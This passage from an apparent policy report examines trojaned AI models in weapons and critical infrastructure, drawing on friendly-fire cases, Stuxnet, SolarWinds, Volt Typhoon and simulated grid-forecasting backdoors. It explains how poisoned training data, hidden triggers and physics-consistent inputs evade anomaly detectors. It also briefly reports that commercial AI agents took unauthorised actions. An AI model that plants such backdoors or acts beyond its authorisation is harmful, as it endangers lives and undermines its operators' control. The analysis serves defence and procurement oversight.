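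On 2 April two Patriot missiles hit an American F/A-18C and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, as The Register (2004) reported. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, studied both shootings and noted that the encrypted IFF had performed badly in many earlier exercises. It was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

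The board also explained why even a small error rate was dangerous. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles, so there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each real target. With some 60 batteries in the field, Patriots might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If the system had mistaken a friend for an enemy once in a million observations, 2 million observations would have produced two shootings. Few acceptance tests could measure an error rate that low. The system still did its main job well, and the board judged that it had stopped eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth.

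### Whether a person would catch a compromised system

Armed forces often answer concerns about AI by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, has said that humans retain final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. The Tornado's loss shows that this authority can do little to prevent a mistake, because a person who knows only what the machine displays has no good reason to overrule it. The Patriot crew could have held fire, but their radar display showed an incoming missile, the IFF check seemed to confirm it, and they had only a relayed radio link to anyone with a wider view of the airspace.

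Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, people using it were more likely to miss the event than those without it. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice even though fully reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it. This suggests that people need independent information to catch an automated system's errors, but that having it may not be enough.

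People do not always trust machines too much. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) describes an identification experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those who knew a little relied on it too heavily, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. Training could therefore help, although the participants were members of the public answering a survey without the pressure of a real attack.

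Removing the automation would not remove the errors either. In a third friendly-fire incident in 2003, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site. People can also prevent a mistaken launch. An eyewitness quoted by The Register described a technician from Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, bursting through a door and shouting "Don't shoot!" When someone's intervention or hesitation saves an aircraft, a public inquiry rarely follows, so accident reports probably make human oversight look worse than it is.

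The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more oversight and control. That is sensible advice for an error-prone system, but a trojan poses a harder problem. A trojaned classifier could be right for years, giving its operators more reason to trust it. They would need a way to check its answers independently and enough time to do so. They might have neither in a heavy missile attack, which is what the Patriot's largely automatic mode was meant for.

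### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. It is the worst recent targeting error that officials have linked to AI. By July, the Associated Press (2026) reported, the Trump administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the Pentagon's findings. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, the inquiry was almost complete in October, but senior officials intended to keep its findings secret until after the elections.

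Most of what is known about the inquiry comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg. They blamed flawed intelligence, old imagery, haste and over-reliance on AI. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and US records still listed the site as a military facility. The New Indian Express reports that an analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 but entered them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. According to The Decoder, that database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates.

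US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Palantir's Maven system helped cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, officials said in an account relayed by Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The Pentagon had cut the teams that assess risks to civilians, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

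Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it, and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. After the strike, it added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, which suggests the earlier version did not do this, or did it poorly. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* had already quoted sources who blamed people. Reviewers who had outdated information and did not compare old and new satellite pictures would have had little reason to doubt the target.

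These accounts largely agree. No public evidence shows that an AI model mistook the school for a base or chose it independently. Staff seem to have relied on the software for a check it did not perform, which would be a failure of human oversight and a form of automation bias. Crootof (2026) compares Minab with American strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and 10 civilians in 2021. Those earlier mistakes make it difficult to say how much AI contributed in 2026. The strongest argument that it did contribute is that Maven let staff prepare targets much faster than anyone could check the records behind them.

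### Boats, drones and the purpose of testing

Several autonomous weapons have failed in American tests since 2025, with less serious results. In May 2025, the US Navy was launching 30 drone boats that used Lattice, a software platform made by the defence company Anduril, when boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. Personnel worked overnight and towed them ashore by nine the next morning, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. Four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and checked the software configuration. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

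The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen boats stalled, while Anduril mentioned only several that needed a tow. The boats may have stopped because their software was designed to make them idle when something went wrong. That is a reasonable precaution in a crowded exercise, but in combat it would make the boats stationary targets.

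In July 2025, a boat stalled in another Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second boat hit it and vaulted over its deck, Reuters reported. One boat was built by Saronic and the other by its competitor BlackSea. In August, an Anduril drone designed to intercept other drones crashed in Oregon and started a 22-acre fire, according to The Daily Upside. Two of Anduril's Altius drones crashed in Air Force tests that November.

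AI may not have caused these failures, although the systems involved used it. Public accounts attribute the stalled boats to software but do not establish whether a trained model or ordinary code was at fault, and they do not give the cause of the Oregon crash. The incidents also show how widely one supplier's software can be used. The Marine Corps is adding Anduril's Anvil interceptor to its defences against small drones, and operators control it through Lattice. A flaw in the shared parts of Lattice could affect both boats and interceptors.

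An Anduril spokesperson told Reuters that the crashes were isolated examples from hundreds of tests, and that test failures were "a natural – and intentional" part of improving a system. She added that the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours, but gave no results for those flights, and Reuters could not establish how many had failed. The trade journalist Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* that the company runs thousands of tests a year and fixed the fault in the boats before testing resumed. Anduril also argued that an "85 percent solution" in soldiers' hands now is better than a perfect one that arrives too late.

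The company is right that a test programme without failures would probably be too easy, and a handful of crashes is weak evidence about reliability without the total number of flights. If a fault stops boats in a harbour exercise, engineers can also fix it before a war. But this defence applies only to faults that tests reveal, and tests may not reveal a trojan. The case for an 85 per cent solution also assumes that the enemy cannot influence when the other 15 per cent occurs.

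Developers of commercial AI agents also reported failures of control in 2026, saying that some agents had taken actions nobody had authorised.

### Telling an accident from sabotage

Investigators can't reliably tell a trojan from an accident by its timing. An enemy can time a trojan to do the most harm, but combat also makes accidents more likely. The battery at Dhahran, for example, had run for 100 hours because of the war.

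The suspicious timing of a failure would justify a closer look, but would prove very little about whether a trojan caused it. Suppose that trojans cause one in 1,000 serious failures and act only in a campaign's most critical hours, which make up 1 per cent of a system's running time. If accidents were spread evenly over time, there would be a 9 per cent chance that a trojan had caused any given failure in those hours. If the strain of combat made accidents ten times as frequent in those hours, that chance would fall to about 1 per cent.

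Evidence can also fit both accident and sabotage. No public evidence suggests that anyone sabotaged the Tornado, but a saboteur who wanted to disable its IFF discreetly would have aimed for much the same result, in which the system passed its ground check and then failed to reply in the air without warning the crew. The inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder, its wreckage and witness statements, but could offer only a likely explanation for why the IFF did not reply. Similarly, an intruder who changed a school's entry in a targeting database to "military" could cause a strike like the one on Minab. To rule this out, investigators would need a trustworthy log of who had changed the entry and when.

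GAO could be confident about the cause of the Dhahran failure because its staff could read the Patriot's target-tracking code, including the machine instructions that caused the error, and the size of the error matched the arithmetic. Investigators of a neural network have no such instructions to read. If they have the exact weights and a recording of the sensor data, they can replay the failure, then alter the recording piece by piece until the mistake disappears. This might show that the patch on a soldier's sleeve triggered the mistake, but not whether anybody had planted that response.

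Armed forces often lack the records needed to establish why a weapon malfunctioned. The Patriots of 1991 had no built-in data recorder, and the Defense Science Board complained that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of the 2003 incidents. Investigators also have little reason to keep looking for sabotage once they have found an ordinary cause that seems sufficient. The absence of sabotage from these reports is therefore good evidence that none occurred at Dhahran, where an arithmetic error explains the whole failure, but weaker evidence for cases with incomplete records.

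Investigators may be unable to establish whether AI was used in a strike, which leaves them with no model to examine for a trojan. In March 2026, a US military spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific airstrikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

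## What past sabotage shows about supply chains and critical infrastructure

Accident reports seldom settle whether an enemy tampered with a weapon. In a few other cases, investigators have established that a state tampered with equipment or software, and American agencies say that China is now holding hidden access to US infrastructure in reserve. None of these cases involved a trojan in an AI model, so they are mainly evidence about the motives and patience of states, and about which precautions fail. The sample is also skewed, because the public knows only about operations that someone discovered or that the attacker eventually put to use.

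### Stuxnet and the false readings at Natanz

Stuxnet was a malicious program that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Banerjee and Aarne cite it as a precedent for a state sabotaging military technology. Centrifuges separate uranium isotopes by spinning gas very fast, and small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers (PLCs) regulate them. The plant's control network had no internet connection, so the program probably arrived on a contractor's USB drive or laptop.

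Analysts at the security company Symantec analyzed the code. One version monitored the centrifuges for about two weeks, raised the frequency of their motors from 1,064 hertz to 1,410 for 15 minutes, then did nothing for nearly a month before lowering it to 2 hertz for 50 minutes. An earlier version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then closed valves so that gas pressure built up. It replayed the recording in a loop during the attack, so operators saw normal readings.

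Stuxnet also had something very like a trigger. The speed attack began only if the program found a particular type of Siemens controller connected to at least 33 motor drives from two specific manufacturers, running within a certain range of frequencies. Stuxnet infected about 100,000 computers but found its target on almost none of them. A laboratory that ran it on an ordinary office computer would have seen it spread but not sabotage anything.

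A Belarusian security firm discovered Stuxnet in June 2010, about a year after the speed-changing version began to spread. Researchers later traced the valve version back to 2007. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in the winter of 2009–10. Outside experts think Stuxnet was probably the cause, though that model of centrifuge often broke down even without sabotage. Unnamed officials told the *New York Times* in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built the program. Most specialists accept this, but neither government has admitted it.

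Stuxnet is the closest of these cases to a trojan in an AI model, since it waited for a rare condition and hid its effects. Its false readings worked because they came through the controller the attackers had compromised. An AI system that both runs a process and reports on it to the operator would have the same weakness, and a separate gauge would help in either case. A trojaned model's purpose would be harder to work out after discovery, though. Symantec could tell what Stuxnet was for because the code listed the equipment it targeted, whereas a model's weights contain no such list.

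### SolarWinds and the trusted update

SolarWinds sold network-management software called Orion to businesses and government agencies. Hackers entered its network in 2019 and planted a program on the system that built new versions of Orion. Whenever a build began, this program replaced one source file with a version containing the hackers' code, then restored the original afterwards, so a developer who read the source code would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds signed the finished updates with its own certificate and began sending them out in March 2020.

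Up to 18,000 customers installed a tampered update. Its code lay dormant for up to two weeks, checked for security tools and contacted a server controlled by the hackers, who then chose which victims to pursue. By February 2021 the White House had counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies among them, some 0.6 per cent of the customers who may have installed the update. The other customers saw nothing happen, which made the operation harder to notice.

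The security company FireEye exposed the SolarWinds attack in December 2020, nine months after the first tampered updates. Attackers had stolen FireEye's own hacking tools, and one clue was a new phone registered to an employee's account. As far as anyone knows, the attackers used their access only for espionage, but it would also have allowed sabotage. In April 2021 the US government formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Russia denies responsibility. Public technical evidence points to a single, very capable group, but the identification of the SVR rests partly on intelligence that outsiders cannot check.

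The customers' checks correctly confirmed that SolarWinds had signed the update, but SolarWinds didn't know what it contained. A checksum on a model's weights would likewise miss a trojan that was already in the developer's own copy. Other trusted tools could also introduce a trojan. Developers often train robots in simulators that somebody else wrote, and *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) describes how a malicious simulator can plant a trojan in the robot's control software without reading or changing the rewards used to train it. The trojan carried over from simulation to real robots.

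The SolarWinds hackers, however, had a live connection to their victims, which let them look around, choose what to do and change their minds, but also left traces that FireEye could follow. A trojaned classifier doesn't open a connection or register a phone. It gives a wrong answer when the trigger appears, which is less useful to the attacker than a live connection but leaves less for the defender to find.

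### The pagers

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers exploded in Lebanon and parts of Syria, and hand-held radios exploded the next day. Most of the devices belonged to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, which had gone back to pagers because it feared that Israel was tracking mobile phones. Lebanese authorities counted at least 37 dead, including children, and about 3,000 wounded over the two days.

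Reuters later reported that each pager's battery contained about six grams of plastic explosive, in a thin sheet between its two cells, and a detonator without the usual metal parts. When the pagers arrived in February 2024, Hezbollah put them through airport-style scanners, and no alarm went off. Some users noticed that the batteries ran down quickly, but nobody investigated this thoroughly enough. The pagers carried the brand of a Taiwanese company, which said that a firm in Hungary had made them under licence. The *New York Times* reported that the Hungarian firm was an Israeli front.

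The pagers were in use for about seven months before they exploded. The *Washington Post* reported that Hezbollah had been using the radios since 2015 and that Israel had listened in through them. Attribution is stronger here than in the other cases because Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu acknowledged in November 2024 that he had approved the pager operation.

So states do plant hidden access in equipment, and at least one has sold the equipment itself. The buyer's inspection was reasonable, but like an accuracy test on a trojaned model, it checked for a different problem from the one that was there. Spares from the same batch would not have helped, just as spare drones don't help if they all run the same model.

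The explosive gave the pagers a new capability, whereas a trojan can misuse only the equipment and authority that the operator has already given the model, which is a good reason to give the model little of either. The pagers also went to a single customer. A trojan in a widely used commercial model would reach millions of people, some of whom might be the attacking state's own citizens, and any of them might stumble on the trigger. A state therefore has more reason to target models built for one buyer, or to choose triggers that only one buyer would ever meet. The pagers could be used only once because everybody knew about them afterwards, which gives a state an incentive to save such an attack for a moment that matters.

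The Blaze's *China’s hackers are hiding in plain sight* (2026), an opinion column, reports that the White House declared a national emergency over foreign-made equipment for the bulk power system on 26 August 2026. The order lets officials block purchases and isolate or replace risky components. It is evidence of government concern, but does not by itself show that anyone has found a planted device.

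### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the US government links to the Chinese state. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) reports that the group gained access to infrastructure on the American mainland and on Guam, an island with large US bases, from mid-2021. Microsoft exposed it in May 2023. The group may have entered some networks much earlier, as Digital Watch's *Intelligence advisory* reports indications that it had been inside certain victims' systems for at least five years.

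The hackers broke in, often through routers and similar devices at the edge of a network, and then used tools already built into the system, so the method hardly involved a supply chain. According to guidance posted by IC3, the FBI's centre for reporting internet crime, the group does not rely on malware to keep its access. A virus scanner may therefore find no foreign program to flag.

The US transport security agency listed communications, energy, transport and water among the sectors where the government had confirmed break-ins (TSA, 2024). The hackers' purpose is inferred. SoS-VO's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* quotes three US agencies' judgement that the hackers were positioning themselves for disruptive or destructive attacks in a major crisis or conflict with the United States. Microsoft had reached a similar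 conclusion in 2023, but with only "medium confidence".

Some later evidence supports the same conclusion. Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, said that a group closely linked to Volt Typhoon had got "inside the control loop" at American utilities in 2025. Lee argued that everything the group took was useful for causing disruption rather than as intellectual property, SoylentNews reports. Dragos sells protection against such hackers, and its account of malware in the utilities is hard to reconcile with the official description of a group that can operate without malware, though the group could well use different methods in different places.

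The hackers also kept operating after one attempt to stop them. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a second network, called Silent Train by researchers, that they had run for about three years. It consists of hacked routers and other devices, and *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the hackers could assemble a new chain of them in under two minutes. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) puts the number of infiltrated critical infrastructure networks in the hundreds. The Vanguard USA's summary of that article says that the researchers notified hundreds of victims, but these included universities and IT firms, so the number of power or water companies is probably much lower.

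Several allied governments and private companies agree that Volt Typhoon's hackers work for the Chinese state. China publicly denies this, although the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the attacks at a private meeting. No public evidence shows that the group has turned anything off yet, and if the agencies are right, it is deliberately holding back.

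Volt Typhoon is good evidence that a state could have a motive to plant a trojan in an AI system. It suggests that a state may spend years preparing to damage infrastructure it does not intend to touch in peacetime, and a trojan would serve that purpose. But the hackers used stolen access and standard tools, so the case is poor evidence that a state would choose a trojan. A planner with that access and those tools might see little need for one, since a trojan takes more skill to plant and cannot adapt to conditions its makers did not expect. However, a trojan needs no upkeep. Changing passwords and replacing a router can shut a hacker out of a utility, but neither would affect a model's weights.

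### A bad update without an attacker

CrowdStrike, the security company that tested DeepSeek-R1, caused one of the largest computer failures on record. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update to its Falcon software, which runs deep inside the Windows operating system to detect intruders. The update crashed about 8.5 million computers. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but machines that had already crashed could not download the correction, and staff had to repair many by hand. Hospitals postponed procedures, and Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights.

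Microsoft estimated that the 8.5 million machines were less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers. The damage was disproportionately large because large organisations that run essential services were the most likely to buy the software.

CrowdStrike's own investigation found a mismatch between two parts of its software. One expected 21 pieces of data, and the other supplied 20. Earlier updates and the tests accepted any value for the twenty-first item, so the software never looked it up and the mismatch did no harm. The July update was the first to require a particular value, and the software crashed when it tried to read the missing item. Like the Patriot's clock error, the flaw had been in service for months, and testing missed it because the tests left out the condition that triggered it.

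Armed forces that rely on a few commercial models face the same concentration of risk, and suppliers can replace a hosted model for all users at once. The usual remedy is to release an update to a small group first. This would have caught the CrowdStrike fault within minutes, because a crashed computer is obvious, but it would miss a trojan set to activate on a date next year, because the first group would see nothing wrong.

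### Where AI sits in a power station or waterworks

Operational technology (OT) means the computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as turbines, valves and breakers. The best public overview of AI in these systems is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with the National Security Agency (NSA) and seven other agencies, and together the nine agencies represent seven countries. The table condenses the guidance's list of AI uses, from those in the machinery to those in the office.

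| Level | Typical equipment | Uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Field devices | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train models |
| Local controllers | PLCs | Spotting anomalies, balancing loads, keeping equipment in a known safe state |
| Local supervision | Operators' screens and control software | Warning of early signs of equipment trouble |
| Site-wide supervision | Archives of plant data | Predicting maintenance, advising operators |
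| Business networks | Office computers | Improving workflows, analysing plant data, detecting threats |

Most of these uses are advisory. A model acts on the equipment only at the second level, and that model is small and pretrained. CISA places large language models mainly on business networks, where they work on data exported from the plant. The list mixes established and potential uses and includes no sites, so it does not show how common each use is.

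Larger models do control some equipment directly. In 2018, Google said it had let an AI system run the cooling in several of its data centres. The system proposed new settings every five minutes, ordinary software checked them against safety limits, and staff could take over at any time. CISA expects suppliers to sell more devices whose built-in AI can change how equipment is controlled. Some devices already come with AI that needs an internet connection, and an operator might not learn this without asking.

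### Simulated attacks on electricity networks

Nobody has publicly documented a trojaned model in a working power grid, but researchers have built them for simulated grids. The most detailed study, *Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), concerns forecasts of solar and wind power. Utilities rely on these forecasts to decide in advance when to charge their batteries, when to buy power and how to schedule the charging of electric cars.

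The attacker poisons the forecasting model's training data so that the model forecasts normally unless its input contains a trigger, a subtle pattern spread over the recent measurements. The trigger makes the model predict whatever would do the most damage, such as plenty of sunshine on a day that will have little. The attacker chooses this false forecast by testing real past days to find those that would upset the utility's plans most, then exaggerating them slightly within physical limits.

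The researchers tested this on four standard model networks with 13, 33, 69 and 123 buses (points where lines and equipment connect). A program planned each day from the forecast, and the researchers scored the plan against what actually happened. The table gives averages over the four networks.

| Task | Shortfall from the best possible plan: clean model | Shortfall: triggered trojan | Voltages out of range: clean model | Voltages out of range: triggered trojan |
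|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling voltage | 11% | 87% | 0.12% | 0.80% |
| Buying and storing power | 1.3% | 18.5% | 0.07% | 0.28% |
| Both, plus car charging | 3.1% | 27.8% | 0.14% | 0.48% |

The trojan made the plans much worse, but the voltage stayed within its limits more than 99 per cent of the time, so in this simulation it did more to raise costs than to damage equipment. The effect was weakest on the largest network in all three tasks, so the percentages may not apply to a national grid with many thousands of buses.

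In one case, Chen and colleagues made the model overestimate solar power on the 33-bus network. This did not change the settings of the devices that regulate voltage, but the batteries charged too little beforehand, so the utility had to buy power at peak prices and cut off cars that were charging in the evening. If the utility had no way to cut them off, the planning program could not find a workable schedule. Chen and colleagues describe this as a severe security failure. It may be one, but the program's failure to find a schedule does not necessarily mean a blackout would follow. The study leaves out what would actually happen because that depends on how each utility has set up its equipment.

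The study also scored plans without simulating how a real network would respond, such as through relays that disconnect overloaded lines or an engineer who notices that the sky is cloudy. The attacker needs to poison the data beforehand and also get the trigger into the utility's measurements on the chosen day. Although the study assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the model's design, the method trains the model and its trigger together, which fits a dishonest supplier better than an outsider who only contributes data.

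Given that access, the trojan was hard to detect. On clean data for the 33-bus network, the trojaned model's average error was 0.172, against 0.163 for a model without the trojan. Two programs that look for abnormal data had AUCs of about 0.50, no better than guessing. Like Stuxnet's builders, an attacker who wants to do serious harm also needs engineering knowledge of the plant. An older attack that aimed only for a wrong forecast, ignoring how the utility would use it, worsened the most complex task by 17 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for the new one.

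*Physics-Constrained Backdoor Attacks on Power System Fault Localization* (2022) covers a different task, finding which line has failed. The researchers used a small amount of poisoned data to trojan a model for a simulated 68-bus system, and designed the trigger to obey the laws of physics so that checks for impossible measurements would not catch it. The model still did well on clean data, but when the trigger was present it gave the wrong location, which could send a repair crew to the wrong line while the real fault remained.

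Intrusion detection also matters here because it might alert a utility to a group like Volt Typhoon. A hacker could combine an ordinary break-in with a trojaned detector like the one Høyheim and colleagues built, although their test involved no power equipment.

### What stands between a bad model and the machinery

A physical interlock is a device that prevents a dangerous state regardless of the computer's commands. In a boiler, for example, steam pushes open a spring-loaded relief valve when the pressure passes a set point. A trojaned model could raise the heat, but it could not keep the valve closed. Interlocks are the best protection available against an unknown flaw because they work even if nobody knows the flaw exists.

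Interlocks have limits, though. They prevent dangerous conditions, but not failures that are only costly, such as a battery being empty in the evening. They can also cause the outage an attacker wants, because a relay protects a line by disconnecting it. Many modern safety systems are also computers, so they can be attacked too. In 2017, a program called Triton reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The attackers made a mistake and the plant shut down safely, which led to the program's discovery.

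Keeping the AI system's advice separate from control of the plant adds another barrier. CISA recommends that a plant send data out to the AI system without giving it a standing connection back in, so that a hacker who took over the AI system could not use it to reach the valves. An operator could still believe bad advice and adjust the valves accordingly. The trigger could also still reach the AI system in the plant's own measurements, as it would in the attack that Chen and colleagues simulated.

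The last resort is to run the plant by hand, which requires people who remember how. CISA warns that staff who rely on AI can lose the skill. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security*, reports a survey by the SANS Institute, a training organisation, in which only 15 per cent of respondents said that their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. The figure comes from *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, in which the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, argues for more attention to OT security. The answers are respondents' own estimates, though people are unlikely to understate how well prepared their employers are.

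### What the agencies recommend

The December 2025 guidance builds on these barriers. It advises operators to first consider whether an established method would do the job without AI. If they do use AI, they should limit a model's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, and set thresholds at which the plant reverts to conventional automation or manual work. The guidance says that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions. It also says staff should learn to check a model's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or the sound of a machine, a precaution that would have helped at Natanz.

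CISA also wants operators' contracts with suppliers to spell out which products contain AI, where the models come from and who hosts them, and to let the operator switch AI features off. Suppliers should disclose signs that a model can give improper advice. The document states that it imposes no requirements.

The guidance is less useful against trojans than against malfunctions. It tells operators to consider data poisoning, watch for anomalies and attack their own models in red-team exercises. It does not say how to establish that a purchased model is clean, understandably, since no reliable method exists. Its advice on fallback and separation is more valuable because it would limit the damage from an undetected flaw.

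Newer guidance extends this work to AI agents. NSA (2026) announced a joint document in April 2026 on agents in critical infrastructure, including the defence sector. CISA (2026) lists the risks of agents gaining more access than they should, behaving unexpectedly and leaving nobody clearly accountable. In October, the NSA published advice on applying "zero trust" to OT in national security and defence systems. Zero trust means assuming that an intruder may already be inside and checking every user, device and message. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* reports that the NSA says the growing use of AI in these systems creates new risks. Checking every message would help against a hacker posing as a legitimate device, but a trojaned model's messages would pass because they come from a legitimate device.

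### Why this is a military matter

Military bases depend on civilian infrastructure. Their radars, fuel pumps and command posts run mostly on power generated off base, their staff drink water from local systems, and much of their communications traffic travels over commercial cables. The Defense Science Board warned in 2008 that a long failure of the civilian grid posed an unacceptable risk to critical military missions. An enemy trying to delay an American deployment might therefore find it easier to attack a waterworks than the base it supplies.

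Volt Typhoon's break-ins fit this reasoning. Microsoft thought the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia, and Guam would be important in a war over Taiwan. The Vanguard USA reports that the group's newer network concentrated on Hawaii, California and Texas, mostly targeting government bodies, defence contractors and universities with defence ties. The researchers warn that they saw only part of its activity. Hackers linked to Iran have gone beyond preparation. Edwards (2026), in *Federal Agencies Update Warning on Iranian Cyber Actors Targeting PLCs*, describes how they disrupted controllers at American infrastructure sites and tried to alter what operators saw on their displays. They got in through devices connected to the open internet, which takes much less effort than a supply-chain attack.

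CISA's CI Fortify programme asks utilities to prepare for a time when they can trust neither the internet nor their suppliers. Cybersecurity Dive reports that utilities should identify "critical customers", such as nearby military bases, agree how much service each needs, and be able to deliver it in isolation "for weeks to months". Most respondents in the SANS survey could not fully manage even 48 hours. ASD's ACSC (2026), Australia's cyber security centre, adds that utilities will compete for fuel, chemicals and specialist help during a crisis. A base with its own generators would presumably compete for the same fuel.

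Isolating a network would block a hacker who needs an outside connection. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* quotes a security executive's objection that isolation does not remove a hacker who is already inside. It would not remove a trojan either. If a utility's forecasting model contained a trojan, disconnecting the network would block a trigger that had to arrive over the internet, but not one that depended on the date or on a pattern in electricity demand that appears when a nearby base mobilises.

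## What the rules require defence buyers to check

A defence buyer can check an outside supplier's AI model in three ways. An origin check identifies who made the model and which government could put pressure on them. A practice check covers how the supplier works, such as who can alter the training data and how well the company guards its network. A model check means running the model or examining its weights. Origin and practice checks make a trojan less likely, but only a model check could find one that an honest supplier had missed. American rules now call for all three in some form. The rules on model checks are the vaguest, and none of the main rules explicitly requires testers to search for trojans.

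### One drone on its way through procurement

Suppose the US Army wants a drone that finds enemy soldiers, and a contractor offers to build it around the soldier classifier. The Army has to write a requirement, sign a contract, test the drone during development and again in realistic operations, authorise its software to run on military networks, and monitor the drone in use.

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main rule for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has chosen. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and a yearly review in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026) argued for a modest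 revision in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. It is unclear whether the department met the 3 September deadline, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules.

That text defines failure broadly, with causes including coding errors, jamming and enemy "infiltration into the industrial supply chain", so the department has to guard against a trojan in the classifier. The aim is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" rather than eliminate them.

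The Army first writes a requirement setting out what the drone must do. There is no trojan to find yet, but the requirement affects whether anyone will be able to look for one later. If the Army asks only for 95 per cent accuracy at a certain range, a contractor can deliver a system that the Army cannot inspect. The Army could also ask for the weights, the training data and a record of who changed them. The directive supports such requests by calling for data sources that staff can audit, but it does not entitle the Army to a copy of anything.

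The directive also requires the drone to keep its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and to stop or ask the operator if it cannot. If ordinary software enforces those limits separately from the model, a trojan in the model could still make the drone ignore soldiers inside the area, but it could not make the drone attack targets outside it.

If the drone will choose its own targets, three senior officials must approve it before formal development and three must approve it before fielding. They must confirm, among other things, that the design deals with tampering and that there are plans for realistic tests. A drone that attacks only soldiers an operator has selected doesn't need this review. Some operator-supervised defensive systems that fire at equipment are also exempt, probably including a Patriot battery in automatic mode.

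The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The directive's separate rules on testing would still apply, but no senior official would have to confirm that the tests had taken place. According to *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual defence authorization acts (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the department must now tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days but does not have to report again if a waiver runs longer than expected.

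When the Army chooses a contractor, it can rule out certain countries of origin and examine the firm's security. The main scheme for examining security is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which assesses contractors that handle certain kinds of sensitive government data. A firm could pass and still deliver a trojaned classifier, because securing a network does not protect against a doctored photograph that the firm itself downloaded as training data.

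**Developmental testing.** Engineers then test the drone while they can still change it. The directive makes the department's Chief Digital and AI Office responsible for guidance on testing AI in weapons. The office's published frameworks divide testing into tests of the model alone, the system built around it, how people use that system, and the whole in realistic operations. Tests of the model alone offer the best chance of finding a trojan, because testers can run the model millions of times and, if they have its weights, examine its internals.

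The directive requires testers to verify that the AI is robust "according to design requirements", so a test based on poor requirements will also be poor. Testers must also analyse unexpected behaviour, and the services must design AI to withstand adversarial attacks. Testers could look for adversarial weaknesses and trojans at the same time by running trigger inversion on the classifier. The directive doesn't require this, and they can't do it if the contractor keeps the weights.

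Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the drone's algorithms on new data, so that the Army can correct mistakes it discovers in the field. This requirement is sensible, given that the corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran a day late. But a system built for frequent retraining keeps taking in new data and weights, and each delivery gives an attacker another chance to tamper with it.

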